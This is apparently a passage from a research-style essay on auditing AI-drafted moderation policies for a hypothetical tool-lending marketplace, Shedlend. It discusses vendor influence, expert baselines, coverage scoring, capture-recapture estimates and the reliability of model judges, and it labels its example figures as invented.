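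A language model writes new sentences each time, so its omissions are unlikely to be this uniform. But the case shows that a gap in a shared drafting tool can reach many organisations and remain after the tool's maker knows about it.

### What a shared omission costs

Suppose ten marketplaces have policies that each have a 10% chance of lacking a rule on recalled tools. In the first case, the gaps are independent, as they might be if ten separate teams wrote the policies. In the second, one model wrote all ten, and either all of them have the rule or none do.

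| | Independent gaps | Same gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of marketplaces without the rule | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all ten have the rule | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that at least five lack it | 0.16% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten lack it | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

If the gaps are independent, the chance that all ten policies have the rule is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The shared draft is better by that measure, and the average number of gaps is the same, but its worst case is worse. With independent gaps, someone selling recalled nail guns would usually find at most one or two marketplaces that accept them, and a safety team whose policy lacked the rule could find it in a competitor's. If the shared draft lacked the rule, the seller could use all ten marketplaces, and comparing the policies would not reveal the gap.

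Real drafts fall between these extremes, because deployers use different models and edit the results. The same reasoning applies to decisions. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off, even if it is more accurate than each firm's alternative, because the firms then make the same mistakes.

### A test across products

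An experiment could measure the effect directly. It might use four models and six products, some closely related (Shedlend and a marketplace for used tools) and some not (a babysitting app and a companion chatbot). Each model would draft five policies for every product. For comparison, two teams of experts would separately write a policy for each product, supervised so that nobody consults a model.

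The researchers would then break every policy into separate items, each with a harm, the conditions under which the rule applies and the required response. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) takes a similar approach to topics by measuring similarity between extracted keywords instead of full texts. This keeps official-sounding language from inflating the scores. People who don't know who wrote each policy would decide which items match. The similarity between the policies for products A and B would be:

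overlap = (items in both policies) ÷ (items in either policy)

The main result for each model is the average overlap between its drafts for different products, minus the average overlap between the experts' policies for the same products. Suppose the experts list 20 items for Shedlend and 20 for the babysitting app, with 6 in common. The two lists contain 34 different items, so the overlap is 6 ÷ 34, or 18%. If a model's two lists of 20 have 12 items in common, their overlap is 12 ÷ 28, or 43%, which is 25 percentage points higher than the experts'.

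Repeated drafts for the same product provide a baseline for that figure. If two drafts for Shedlend share 13 items, their overlap is 48%, hardly more than the overlap between Shedlend and the babysitting app. Changing the product would then have made little more difference than asking the same question again.

High overlap could still be harmless if the shared items belong in both policies. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity has meaning only in context and that the people affected should specify which differences matter. The experts should therefore mark, before seeing any drafts, which of their items apply to most products and which are specific to one. Drafts that include the common items but miss the specific ones are poorly suited to their products. If the drafts include both, any overlap beyond the common items probably comes from unnecessary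 rules, which are easier to fix.

Long lists can overlap more just because they are long, so the researchers would need to cut all the lists to the same length by the same method. The study of highlighted sentences shows how much that choice can matter. They should also run the test with both a one-line description and the product's full documents, since the evidence on whether context helps is mixed. Six products give 15 pairs, but each product appears in five of them, so one unusual product could affect a third of the comparisons. A first experiment of this size could detect a large effect, but detecting a small one would require more products rather than more drafts for the same six.

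## Whether drafts carry over the vendor's priorities

If one model writes similar rules for very different products, the shared rules may reflect its vendor's concerns. The vendor hypothesis is that, compared with an expert's policy, a model's draft gives more weight to harms that the vendor's own policies stress and less to harms that matter to the deployer or its users.

Finding the vendor's concerns in a draft is not enough to support the hypothesis that the draft carries over the vendor's priorities. OpenAI forbids harassment, but so would any expert writing rules for Shedlend. Suppose Shedlend starts paying couriers to carry heavy tools between houses and tracks them through the app. If the draft has ten rules on extremist content and none on lifting injuries or tracking, while an expert's version has the reverse, the hypothesis becomes plausible. The imbalance could still come from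 habits that all AI companies share.

### How a vendor's priorities could reach a draft

A vendor's priorities could reach a draft most directly through training. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries in the Spec and trains its models to respect them. One of the three goals listed in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". In March 2026, OpenAI explained that the preamble should help resolve ambiguity in how to apply the Spec. A request for a risk assessment leaves many details unspecified, so a model might fill them in with harms that would embarrass a large AI company.

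However, the Spec covers a model's own behaviour, not what belongs in another company's policy. A model that refuses to help build a bomb won't necessarily rank bombs high among Shedlend's risks. OpenAI also wants its models to follow developers' instructions within limits OpenAI sets, so a model that followed the Spec well would adopt any priorities Shedlend stated. The vendor's influence should therefore be strongest on matters the prompt leaves out.

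On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the firmest prohibitions unchanged. But the stated purpose of the highest-level rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private information. If training on the Spec affects drafts, policies drafted by newer models might give less weight to chainsaw injuries and more to protecting lenders' addresses.

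The new Spec also lists three sources of risk: manipulation by third parties, failures of the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. These suit a company that makes models. A thief who reads accurate listings to find an empty house fits none of them. Govers and colleagues noticed that their assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, mostly suggested ways the model could fail. The hypothesis predicts this, but much public writing on AI risk is also about model failures, and any vendor's model could have learned from it.

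Deployers also have to accept the vendor's terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit real-money gambling, political campaigning and many other uses. Such terms can also reach deployers through other companies, such as the data company Databricks, which hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation. A draft can reasonably include the terms, because Shedlend could lose access to the model by breaking them, but it is a problem if they take the place of Shedlend's own risks. OpenAI warns that its rules do not replace legal, professional and ethical obligations.

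One of these terms bars customers from using the output of OpenAI's models to train models meant as alternatives to them. OpenAI's reason is that such training can transfer capabilities without the safeguards, but the term clearly serves its business too. Breaking this rule would do no obvious harm to a borrower or lender, so the rule belongs in Shedlend's list of contractual duties rather than its risk assessment.

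A vendor's priorities can also enter a policy through a template, whichever model writes the rest. OpenAI offers developers template policies for teenagers, and all six subjects they cover, from dangerous challenges to violent roleplay, have close counterparts in its current usage policy. Neither document covers teenagers who rely too heavily on AI. A deployer who copies the template therefore gets much the same list that OpenAI applies to its own services, though the list isn't purely OpenAI's, since two outside organisations advised on the template.

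### OpenAI's categories in a public benchmark

A vendor's categories can also influence a draft even when none of the vendor's models is involved. Wu and colleagues tested the Deep Policy Research agent on a public benchmark that takes its categories from OpenAI's moderation classifier. The agent's briefs were OpenAI's official definitions of five of those categories.

A good score therefore partly shows agreement with OpenAI about what counts as hate or harassment. The definition of hate lists eight characteristics, such as race, religion and disability, but not age. Many of Shedlend's lenders are retired, so it might want a rule against posts that insult older members. That rule would raise the benchmark score little or not at all, and could lower it if it led a model to flag posts that the benchmark labels as safe.

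OpenAI has since changed its definition of harassment. In the benchmark, harassment is content that someone could use to torment or annoy people in real life, or that makes harassment more likely. The current definition, which *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes from OpenAI's newer moderation model, covers content that expresses, incites or promotes harassing language towards any target. A polite post that gives a lender's phone number and suggests ringing at 3 a.m. fits the old definition easily but the new one less clearly. For one of the two reader models, the agent's rules helped most on harassment, which means that much of that improvement is agreement with a definition OpenAI no longer uses.

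The same experiment provides some evidence against a strong vendor effect. Deep Policy Research ran on a model from Meta, yet its drafts scored higher on average than those from OpenAI's research agent. If OpenAI's models strongly tended to reproduce OpenAI's priorities, its agent should have had an advantage on OpenAI's categories. The evidence is weak because the agents worked differently and both received OpenAI's definitions, which could have hidden an advantage.

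Wu and colleagues also report that their agent used a wide range of websites and did not directly copy policy documents from model providers such as OpenAI. It relied more on formal articles for the benchmark and more on marketing sites for advertising rules. The paper prints 13 different rules with their sources, which include Wikipedia, a financial regulator, a senator's press release and the Daily Mail, but no AI company.

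This makes direct copying from vendors' web pages unlikely in this experiment, but it doesn't rule out the other routes. Meta's model still wrote the search queries and picked out the relevant rules, so its training could have affected the selection. The agent's briefs also contained OpenAI's categories, so it could keep those categories and fill them with rules from elsewhere. For the advertising rules, the briefs contained Taboola's categories instead. A deployer who wants to reduce this influence should write the list of subjects before choosing a search tool.

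### Risks that governments cover and AI companies omit

The vendor hypothesis matters most where vendors' policies omit something important. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compares eight government policies from the EU, the US and China with 16 policies from nine AI companies. It groups the company policies into 13 sets. The researchers read every line without help from language models and sorted the risks into 314 detailed categories and 45 broader ones.

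The table shows five of the broader categories. The last column compares them with OpenAI's current usage policy.

| Risk | Governments that mention it | Company policies in 2024 | OpenAI's policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to workers' rights and jobs | US | 0 of 13 | Partly covered |
| Unfair market practices | EU, US, China | 2 of 13 | No rule on unfair competition |
| Unsafe autonomous systems | EU, US, China | 6 of 13 | Requires human review of high-stakes actions |
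| Violations of specific rights, such as intellectual property | EU, US, China | 7 of 13 | Bans attempts to infringe intellectual property |
| Privacy violations | EU, US, China | 13 of 13 | Banned |

In 2024, the clearest gap in the company policies was harm to workers. A US executive order from October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, warned against AI that worsens job quality, undermines workers' rights or encourages undue surveillance. None of the policies covered these harms. OpenAI now bans inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and requires human review of high-stakes actions in employment. Neither rule would stop Shedlend from tracking its couriers all day or giving them an exhausting schedule.

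OpenAI's rules have also broadened in other ways. The 2025 policy required human review of high-stakes "decisions", while the 2026 version also covers actions such as transactions and submissions. In 2024, only Stability AI, which makes image generators, had a specific rule on non-consensual nudity, but OpenAI now bans non-consensual intimate content. Anyone testing the vendor hypothesis therefore needs the policy in force when the vendor trained the model, not just the latest one.

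These omissions don't prove that AI companies consider the harms unimportant. The researchers mainly compared acceptable use policies, which list what customers may not do, and a company might deal elsewhere with effects on jobs. Overall, the company policies covered more kinds of risk than the government ones, including self-harm, which government policies often don't address in detail.

Many of the companies' priorities also come from the law. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies, for example, covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's rules for generative AI. The law firm Baker Donelson notes that OpenAI's 2025 rules on professional advice resembled changes Anthropic had announced a few months earlier, and that both fit new US state laws. If an OpenAI model drafts a rule requiring a licensed professional to review medical advice, the rule could reflect OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's,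 or a state law that an expert would also have followed.

### Stated policies and actual habits

Even a vendor's published policy may be a poor guide to how its models behave. Chance and Chang tested this with reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to express pride or closeness. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. Chance and Chang had four moderation systems and four general-purpose models classify the posts, then compared the results with the majority label.

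Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, follows a public list of hazards that defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that this definition, read faithfully, would not cover reclaimed slurs. But the model often flagged reclaimed uses of two of the slurs, and it put nearly everything it flagged in the hate category. WildGuard, a moderation model from AllenAI whose policy doesn't define hate speech, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

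Across the three slurs, agreement between the systems and the community labels ranged from slightly worse than chance to modest (Cohen's kappa of −0.10 to 0.30). It was lowest for the racial slur, where nearly every system did worse than chance. The researchers conclude that how a platform treats a post that reclaims a slur depends more on which vendor's system it uses than on any stated policy. This supports the idea that vendors' models behave differently, but not that the differences follow the vendors' policies.

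However, the test was harder for the models than for the human labellers, who had to assume that each post's author belonged to the group concerned. The models' basic prompt did not include this assumption, so a model might reasonably have treated a post as an outsider's insult. WildGuard is also designed for requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The results are good evidence that these systems handle reclaimed slurs badly, but weaker evidence that they fail to follow their own policies.

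A second prompt added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, along with the missing assumption about the author. F1 rose for three of the systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and fell for two others. Because the prompt added both at once, the definitions may not account for all of the improvement.

For Google's ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform drop that did not help the model tell the two apart. But the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, so this model may also have become slightly better at distinguishing them.

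The longer prompt changed the models' explanations more consistently than their decisions. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in that prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the racial slur was derogatory. The models repeated the policy's language even when they reached the opposite conclusion. A drafted policy could similarly repeat Shedlend's stated concern for couriers in its introduction but contain no rules that protect them. So an auditor should count the rules that protect couriers rather than rely on the introduction.

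### Separating one vendor's influence from common practice

A direct test would give the same brief to models from perhaps four vendors and compare their drafts with each vendor's policies and with experts' versions. At least one vendor would be from China, because companies subject to the same laws may differ in few of their rules. Each model would write 20 policies for Shedlend without web access. Two teams of experts would write their own from the product's documents and the relevant law, without vendors' templates.

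Before reading the drafts, the researchers would record which rules appear in only one vendor's policies, in all of them, or in none. For a rule that only vendor A has:

vendor effect = share of A's drafts with the rule − share of other vendors' drafts with the rule

The table shows invented results for four rules.

| Rule | Vendors with the rule | A's drafts | Other vendors' drafts | Experts include it? | Likely explanation |
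|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No raffles for money | Only A | 60% | 15% | No | A's influence |
| No legal advice from the chatbot without a lawyer's review | All four | 70% | 70% | No | Common practice |
| No recalled tools | None | 10% | 10% | Yes | A gap common to all the models |
| No harassment | All four | 100% | 100% | Yes | A sensible rule |

For raffles, the vendor effect is 45 percentage points. For legal advice, the drafts differ from the experts' policies, but all the vendors' models make the same choice, so changing vendor would not help. The missing rule on recalled tools is important to users, but its absence alone doesn't support the vendor hypothesis, because the omission may simply be an oversight.

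If A's model writes very long policies, it could include the rules that only A has just because it includes more of everything. The researchers should therefore check whether it also includes more of the rules that only B, C or D has. If it does, length is the more likely explanation. They would also need to test several distinctive rules per vendor and several products, since one rule could produce a large difference by chance even with many drafts.

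Researchers could also compare drafts from OpenAI models trained before and after the October 2026 change to OpenAI's Spec, and subtract any change in other vendors' drafts over the same period. If the share of rules about physical injury fell by 10 percentage points in OpenAI's drafts and by 8 points in the others, only 2 points could plausibly come from the new Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec. If the models that follow it most closely also show the largest vendor effect, training would be a more likely cause of that effect.

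Repeating the experiment with different prompts would help identify the other routes. The researchers could allow web searches in one version, include the vendor's usage terms in another, and add a short statement of Shedlend's own priorities, such as injuries, burglary and the treatment of couriers, in a third. If that statement removed most of the vendor effect, deployers would have a simple remedy even without knowing exactly how the vendor's priorities had reached the draft.

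The comparison should use more than what vendors publish, because the slur experiment suggests that models have habits their makers' policies don't describe. The researchers could also ask each model to moderate a set of Shedlend listings without giving it a policy, and record what it removes. If a model removes every listing for an axe and then drafts a ban on axes, its own habits may explain the ban, even if the vendor's policy doesn't mention tools.

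## How to audit a draft against an expert baseline

To find out what a single draft lacks, a deployer needs a policy that experts have written for the same product and a fair way to compare the two. The audit has seven steps:

1. Fix the brief that describes the product and the policy it needs.
2. Have experts write their own policy from that brief before they see any draft.
3. Split both policies into single items.
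4. Have people who don't know which policy is which match the items.
5. Calculate strict, relaxed and severity-weighted coverage.
6. Have experts judge the items that appear only in the draft.
7. Apply both policies to the same cases and compare the decisions.

Suppose Shedlend audits moderation rules that a model drafted for it. The rules cover listings, messages between members and the chatbot's answers. All of Shedlend's figures below are invented.

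### Writing the baseline

The brief should describe what the product does, who uses it and which laws apply, but it shouldn't name harms. A harm named in the brief will probably turn up in both policies, and then the audit can't show whether the model would have included it unprompted. The model should also get every document the experts get. Otherwise a gap in its policy may only mean that it lacked the right document.

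The experts write the baseline before they see the draft because reading a list influences what people think of next. The young users who read about a chatbot's failures then listed more failures, and an expert who receives fifty rules may edit them instead of asking what is missing. The experts also work without a language model, because using one could give the baseline the same gaps as the draft.

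One expert is rarely enough for a baseline, because experts can disagree widely. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), people with legal training judged whether 120 invented AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Three of them rated each system from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One of the six annotators tended to rate about 0.9 points lower than the others, and another 0.6 points higher. For one credit-scoring system, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. The median of 5 hides that one expert thought the system very unlikely to comply. A panel that writes a list of rules should therefore keep an item that only one member proposed and note how many supported it.

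Discussion within the panel may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion, combined with keeping only the judgments researchers felt strongly confident about, raised agreement with researchers outside the pair from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone did not help. Across all confidence levels, agreement went from 53% before discussion to 49% after it. Among strongly confident judgments it rose from 59% to 68%, but each of those figures rests on fewer than 80 comparisons. Asking experts to mark how sure they are of each item takes almost no effort and seems at least as useful as a meeting.

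### What experts and incident records leave out

When the members of a panel are similar, they can all overlook the same thing. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares three sources of AI risks: developers' model cards, a repository of 967 risks from researchers' frameworks, and 869 incidents in a database built from news reports. The table covers five of the seven risk categories and shows the share of each source that falls into each one.

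| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias, toxic content and technical failures, which made up 81% of the risks they mentioned and 51% of the incidents. They said little about people who use AI to harm others, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. If the engineers who built Shedlend's chatbot wrote the baseline, it might have ten rules about wrong answers and none about a thief who joins under a false name, so a draft that covered the thief would get no credit for it.

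Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers also overlook malicious use, but the evidence for this is weak. Malicious use makes up 17% of the researchers' risks and 22% of the incidents, but people labelled the risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. In a check on the researchers' repository, GPT-4o put 32 risks, about 3% of the total, under malicious use when people had put them elsewhere. Mislabelling could therefore account for much of the five-point difference. The finding about developers is more reliable because GPT-4o labelled both sides of that comparison. Even so, a model card describes a model before anyone has built a product on it, so its author has less reason to think of malicious use.

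Incident records, by contrast, contain few harms that build up slowly, such as overreliance, and nothing about a product that has not launched. Rao and colleagues point out that all three sources also lack the views of end users and affected communities. For example, a retired lender might tell Shedlend that borrowers message her repeatedly until she waives the deposit, which engineers wouldn't know and newspapers wouldn't report.

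Shedlend can combine these sources if it does so before anyone reads the draft. An expert panel writes the rules, and someone then checks them against complaints, interviews with a few members and incidents at similar marketplaces. Each rule should list its source. If most of the rules missing from the draft came from interviews, Shedlend could add the interview notes to the next brief.

### Splitting and matching the items

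The auditor should split both policies into items in the same way. "Remove listings for firearms, ammunition and fireworks" could count as one item or three, and if the auditor splits the experts' policy finely but leaves the draft in long paragraphs, the measured coverage will change even though the policies haven't. To turn policies into tests, *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides each sentence until every rule contains a single prohibition, so "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules. An audit can use the same standard, but each item should also keep its conditions, exceptions and required response. Rewriting all the items in the same plain style makes it harder to recognise the model's phrasing.

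After both policies are split into items, the experts' policy has 40 and the draft has 50. Two people who wrote neither policy each match the items on their own, then record how often they agree and settle their differences. The experts shouldn't do the matching themselves, because they know what they meant and may read it into a vague rule.

| Experts' item | Closest item in the draft | Verdict |
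|---|---|---|
| Allow axes and saws if the listing states their condition. | Allow cutting tools whose condition the listing describes. | Full match |
| Remove listings that reveal when the lender's home is empty. | Remove personal information from listings. | Partial match |
| Remove listings for tools that the manufacturer has recalled. | None | Missed |

Two items can be treated as a full match if they would lead to the same decision on every example the matcher can think of. The middle row is only a partial match because a moderator might not consider "Back on Sunday, please collect after that" personal information, even though it reveals that a house is empty.

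Software that compares texts by meaning can suggest candidate matches, but the results depend heavily on its settings. Lu and colleagues counted a question from an existing safety benchmark as covered if one of their own questions was close enough in meaning. Coverage of one benchmark, SOS-Bench, was 9% under their strictest cut-off and 95% under their loosest. Software can also miss matches. Rao and colleagues used two automatic methods to remove duplicate risks, which left 3,588. They then read through the list and cut it by a further 20% by merging similar items and tidying the rest.

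### Scoring the draft

The matchers find a counterpart for 28 of the experts' 40 items, and 16 of those are full matches. Relaxed coverage is 28 ÷ 40, or 70%, and strict coverage is 16 ÷ 40, or 40%. Changing one verdict moves either figure by 2.5 percentage points.

These figures count a rule about rusty garden shears as much as one about burglary. To correct for this, the experts give every item a weight before the matching begins:

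severity-weighted coverage = (total weight of the matched items) ÷ (total weight of all baseline items)

| Severity | Weight | Experts' items | Full matches | Partial matches | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Medium | 3 | 14 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 18 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The weights add up to 100. The full matches account for 34 and the partial matches for 30, so severity-weighted coverage is 34% on the strict measure and 64% on the relaxed one. Both are six points lower than the unweighted figures because the draft does worst on the most serious items. The weights are a matter of judgment, so the audit report should also state that the draft misses four of the eight most severe items, and list those four.

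Coverage does not measure how strict a rule is, so the auditor should also compare the required responses for the 28 matched items. Generating several drafts also helps. If a rule is missing from only one of five drafts, Shedlend can merge the drafts to include it, but if all five lack it, someone has to write it.

### Why the draft's extra items may be right

If each matched item has exactly one counterpart, 22 of the draft's 50 items have no match in the baseline. Some of these may be valid items that the baseline omits, and an auditor who treats the baseline as complete would wrongly count them as errors. When researchers reviewed the unmatched risks that the RiskRAG tool had found for popular models, they judged most of them relevant.

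To judge the extra items fairly, Shedlend recruits another panel, Panel B. It writes its own policy from the same brief, without seeing the draft or the work of the original experts, Panel A. Of Panel B's 36 items, 24 are also on Panel A's list, so Panel A left out 12 rules that other qualified people consider necessary. The auditor mixes these 12 items with the draft's 22 extra ones and asks experts to judge them without knowing where each came from.

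Six of the draft's extra items match rules on Panel B's list. The experts accept another 3 that neither panel had thought of. They reject the remaining 13 because 5 repeat other rules, 5 are too vague to apply and 3 are wrong for Shedlend, including a ban on all blades. Therefore, 37 of the draft's 50 items, or 74%, belong in the policy, instead of the 56% that the comparison with Panel A suggested.

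Panel B also helps in interpreting the coverage figure. The draft's relaxed coverage was 70%, while Panel B matched only 60% of Panel A's items. By that measure the draft did better than a group of experts, but Panel B listed 7 of the 8 most severe items and the draft only 4, so Shedlend still has good reason to prefer the experts' work. Without another expert policy for comparison, an auditor can't tell how much of a shortfall comes from the model and how much from ordinary disagreement among experts.

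### Estimating what neither panel listed

Together the panels listed 52 different items (40 + 36 − 24). Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how many more there are. To count the fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them and later take another catch. The more marked fish in the later catch, the smaller the population is likely to be. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches and *m* is the number of marked fish in the later one, then:

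estimated total = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

For Shedlend, this is 40 × 36 ÷ 24, or 60 items. Panel B found 24 of Panel A's 40 items, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the items that belong in the policy, its 36 items imply a total of 60. Together the panels listed 52 different items, so they would have missed 8. The draft supplied 3 of these, which leaves about 5 that nobody has listed. Even if every assumption holds, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 items.

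The formula's main assumption is that the panels are independent, so an item on Panel A's list is no more likely than any other to be on Panel B's. This is rarely true of safety rules, because some harms are obvious and experts read the same standards. Suppose 15 of the 24 shared items, such as bans on threats and fireworks, are so obvious that any panel would list them. The formula should then apply only to the remaining items, of which Panel A has 25, Panel B has 21 and 9 are shared. That gives 25 × 21 ÷ 9, or about 58, and adding back the 15 obvious items brings the total to about 73.

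The draft provides a way to check for this problem. It contains 20 of the 24 items that both panels listed (83%), but only 14 of the 28 that a single panel listed (50%). Some items are evidently easier to think of than others, so 60 is probably too low. The estimate would have been too high if Shedlend had filled Panel A with security engineers and Panel B with experts on power tools, because the panels would have shared few items even if their combined lists were nearly complete.

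The estimate also depends on how strictly items are matched. If strict matchers had found only 20 shared items, the formula would give a total of 72, and if generous matchers had found 28, it would give 51. The estimated total is best treated as a warning that the baseline has gaps. Panel A's 40 items are at most about two-thirds of what the policy needs, so even a draft that covered all of them would be incomplete.

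If the draft replaces Panel B to save money, the formula underestimates how many items are missing. Models learn from much of the same public material that experts read, so they tend to find the same items. Shedlend's draft has 37 valid items and shares 28 with Panel A, which gives an estimated total of 40 × 37 ÷ 28, or 53. But Shedlend already knows of 55 valid items, 52 from the panels and 3 more from the draft.

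### Whether a model can judge the match

Two people can match 40 items without much trouble, but a company that audits dozens of drafts will want to use a model judge. The evidence on how well model judges work varies with what they have to decide.

Models did well when they had a written rule to apply. Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same documents and AI Act articles that their annotators had. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the annotators' median rating for 113 of the 120 systems. OpenAI's o3 mini was too lenient, rating 54% of the systems above the median and 2% below it. Asking another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its bias but made its ratings less accurate in other ways. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The task may also have been easier than a real assessment, because a model wrote the documents from instructions that specified whether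 and how each system should break the law, and the faults may be plainer than those in a company's own paperwork.

Models did much worse when they had to judge which of two ideas was better. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. In each pair, one researcher had strongly preferred one of the proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 chose the same proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 only narrowly beat chance. No other model clearly beat chance, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to it, although both were among the best models on general tests of multi-step tasks.

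The human figure is also an estimate. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 had little room to reason and no web search. Both might do better with more time, and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

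Two of the biases found by Baig and colleagues matter for an audit. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, the model got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. A model given Shedlend's brief might similarly favour rules that repeat the brief's wording. The judge should therefore be given only the items and the matching instructions, and should be run with the items in both orders.

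Matching is more like the legal task than the choice between proposals, because the model can compare each item with the experts' version. Deciding whether an extra item belongs in the policy is more like choosing a proposal and should stay with people. A reference text doesn't guarantee good judgment, though. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had models take the exam for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber. Model judges often disagreed with the official examiners about the answers, which included a full legal judgment. That is far harder to grade than a one-line rule.

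A lenient judge also inflates the scores of bad drafts more than those of good ones. Suppose a model judge accepts 95% of true matches but finds a match for 25% of the items that have none. A draft that covers 28 of the 40 items would score 74% instead of 70%, while one that covers 12 would score 46% instead of 30%. To measure this error, human reviewers should match a sample of items from both good and poor drafts and compare their verdicts with the judge's.

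### When the drafter and the judge share a blind spot

A model judge is least reliable when it must judge whether a draft is complete without an expert list to compare it with. If a model left recalled tools out of the rules it wrote, it may also overlook them when it reviews those rules. A model from another vendor might catch the omission, but it was trained on similar texts and could overlook them too.

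Leo and colleagues scored ThreatForest's threat models with three model raters, each checking for different kinds of fault. A verifier could confirm a score, but could lower it only by identifying a concrete defect. The raters agreed well about whether attack steps matched the catalogue of known techniques (kappa of 0.78). A judge from another model family then rescored 56 items on the five-level scale. Its scores were within one level of the panel's 97.6% of the time, but matched exactly only about half the time.

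These checks show that the models were fairly consistent, not that they were right. The verifier can lower a score for a missing threat only if it identifies that threat itself. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge can share blind spots with the model that wrote the text, and that two model families might share some. They send the scores to human experts for confirmation, but the published results are the models' own scores.

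An expert list makes the judge less likely to miss what the drafter missed, because it names the missing item. If the list includes recalled tools, the judge only has to check whether the draft mentions them. A shared blind spot can still affect the verdict if the drafter and the judge both read "dangerous items" as including recalled tools but a moderator would not. People should therefore check the judge's partial matches on the most severe items.

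### Testing both policies in use

Two policies with similar items can still produce different decisions, so the last step is to repeat the substitution test from the Taboola experiment, this time with whole policies and Shedlend's own cases.

Some of these cases can come from the policies themselves. Lu and colleagues built a system called POLARIS that generates test questions for chatbots from a written policy. A language model first turns each rule into a logical statement:

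for all x, y, …: if the conditions hold for x, y, …, then rule Rᵢ is violated

The system builds a graph linking the people, objects and actions in these statements, and a model adds plausible connections, for example between a chemistry laboratory and the chemicals kept there. Random walks through the graph produce combinations that no single rule describes. Another model turns each combination into a realistic request. Lu and colleagues measure policy clause coverage, the share of rules broken by at least one generated request.

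This is a good way to find rules that a reader model misapplies, but it can't find rules the policy lacks. A policy with no item on recalled tools has no statement about them to test, so it can reach 100% clause coverage without a test on them. The connections the model adds might happen to lead to a listing for a recalled nail gun, but the listing would violate no rule. Lu and colleagues built their tests from the policies of nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulations. If none of these documents protects workers from constant surveillance, a chatbot could pass every test and still help an employer carry it out.

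Shedlend can partly solve this problem by testing each policy on cases based on the other. For example, Panel A's rule on recalled tools leads to a test case with a recalled nail gun, which the draft fails to remove. Cases based on the draft's valid extra rules expose gaps in Panel A's policy in the same way. Shedlend also needs cases from real use, because some problems appear in neither policy. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that groups a chatbot's past conversations by subject and suggests subjects that the existing rules don't cover. Twelve safety experts at Apple tried it and wrote new rules for problems such as summaries that assumed someone's gender.

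Suppose Shedlend uses 300 cases: 100 that it wrote from Panel A's policy, 100 that it wrote from the draft, and 100 real listings and messages chosen at random. The reader model reaches the same decision under both policies in 255 of them. Panel B judges the other 45 without knowing which policy led to which decision, and sides with Panel A's policy in 31 and with the draft in 14, so the draft leads to 17 more mistakes than Panel A's policy. Panel B should also judge a sample of the 255 cases, since both policies may be wrong about some of them. Shedlend should report the results for the real cases separately, because the invented ones contain far more violations than members would normally post.

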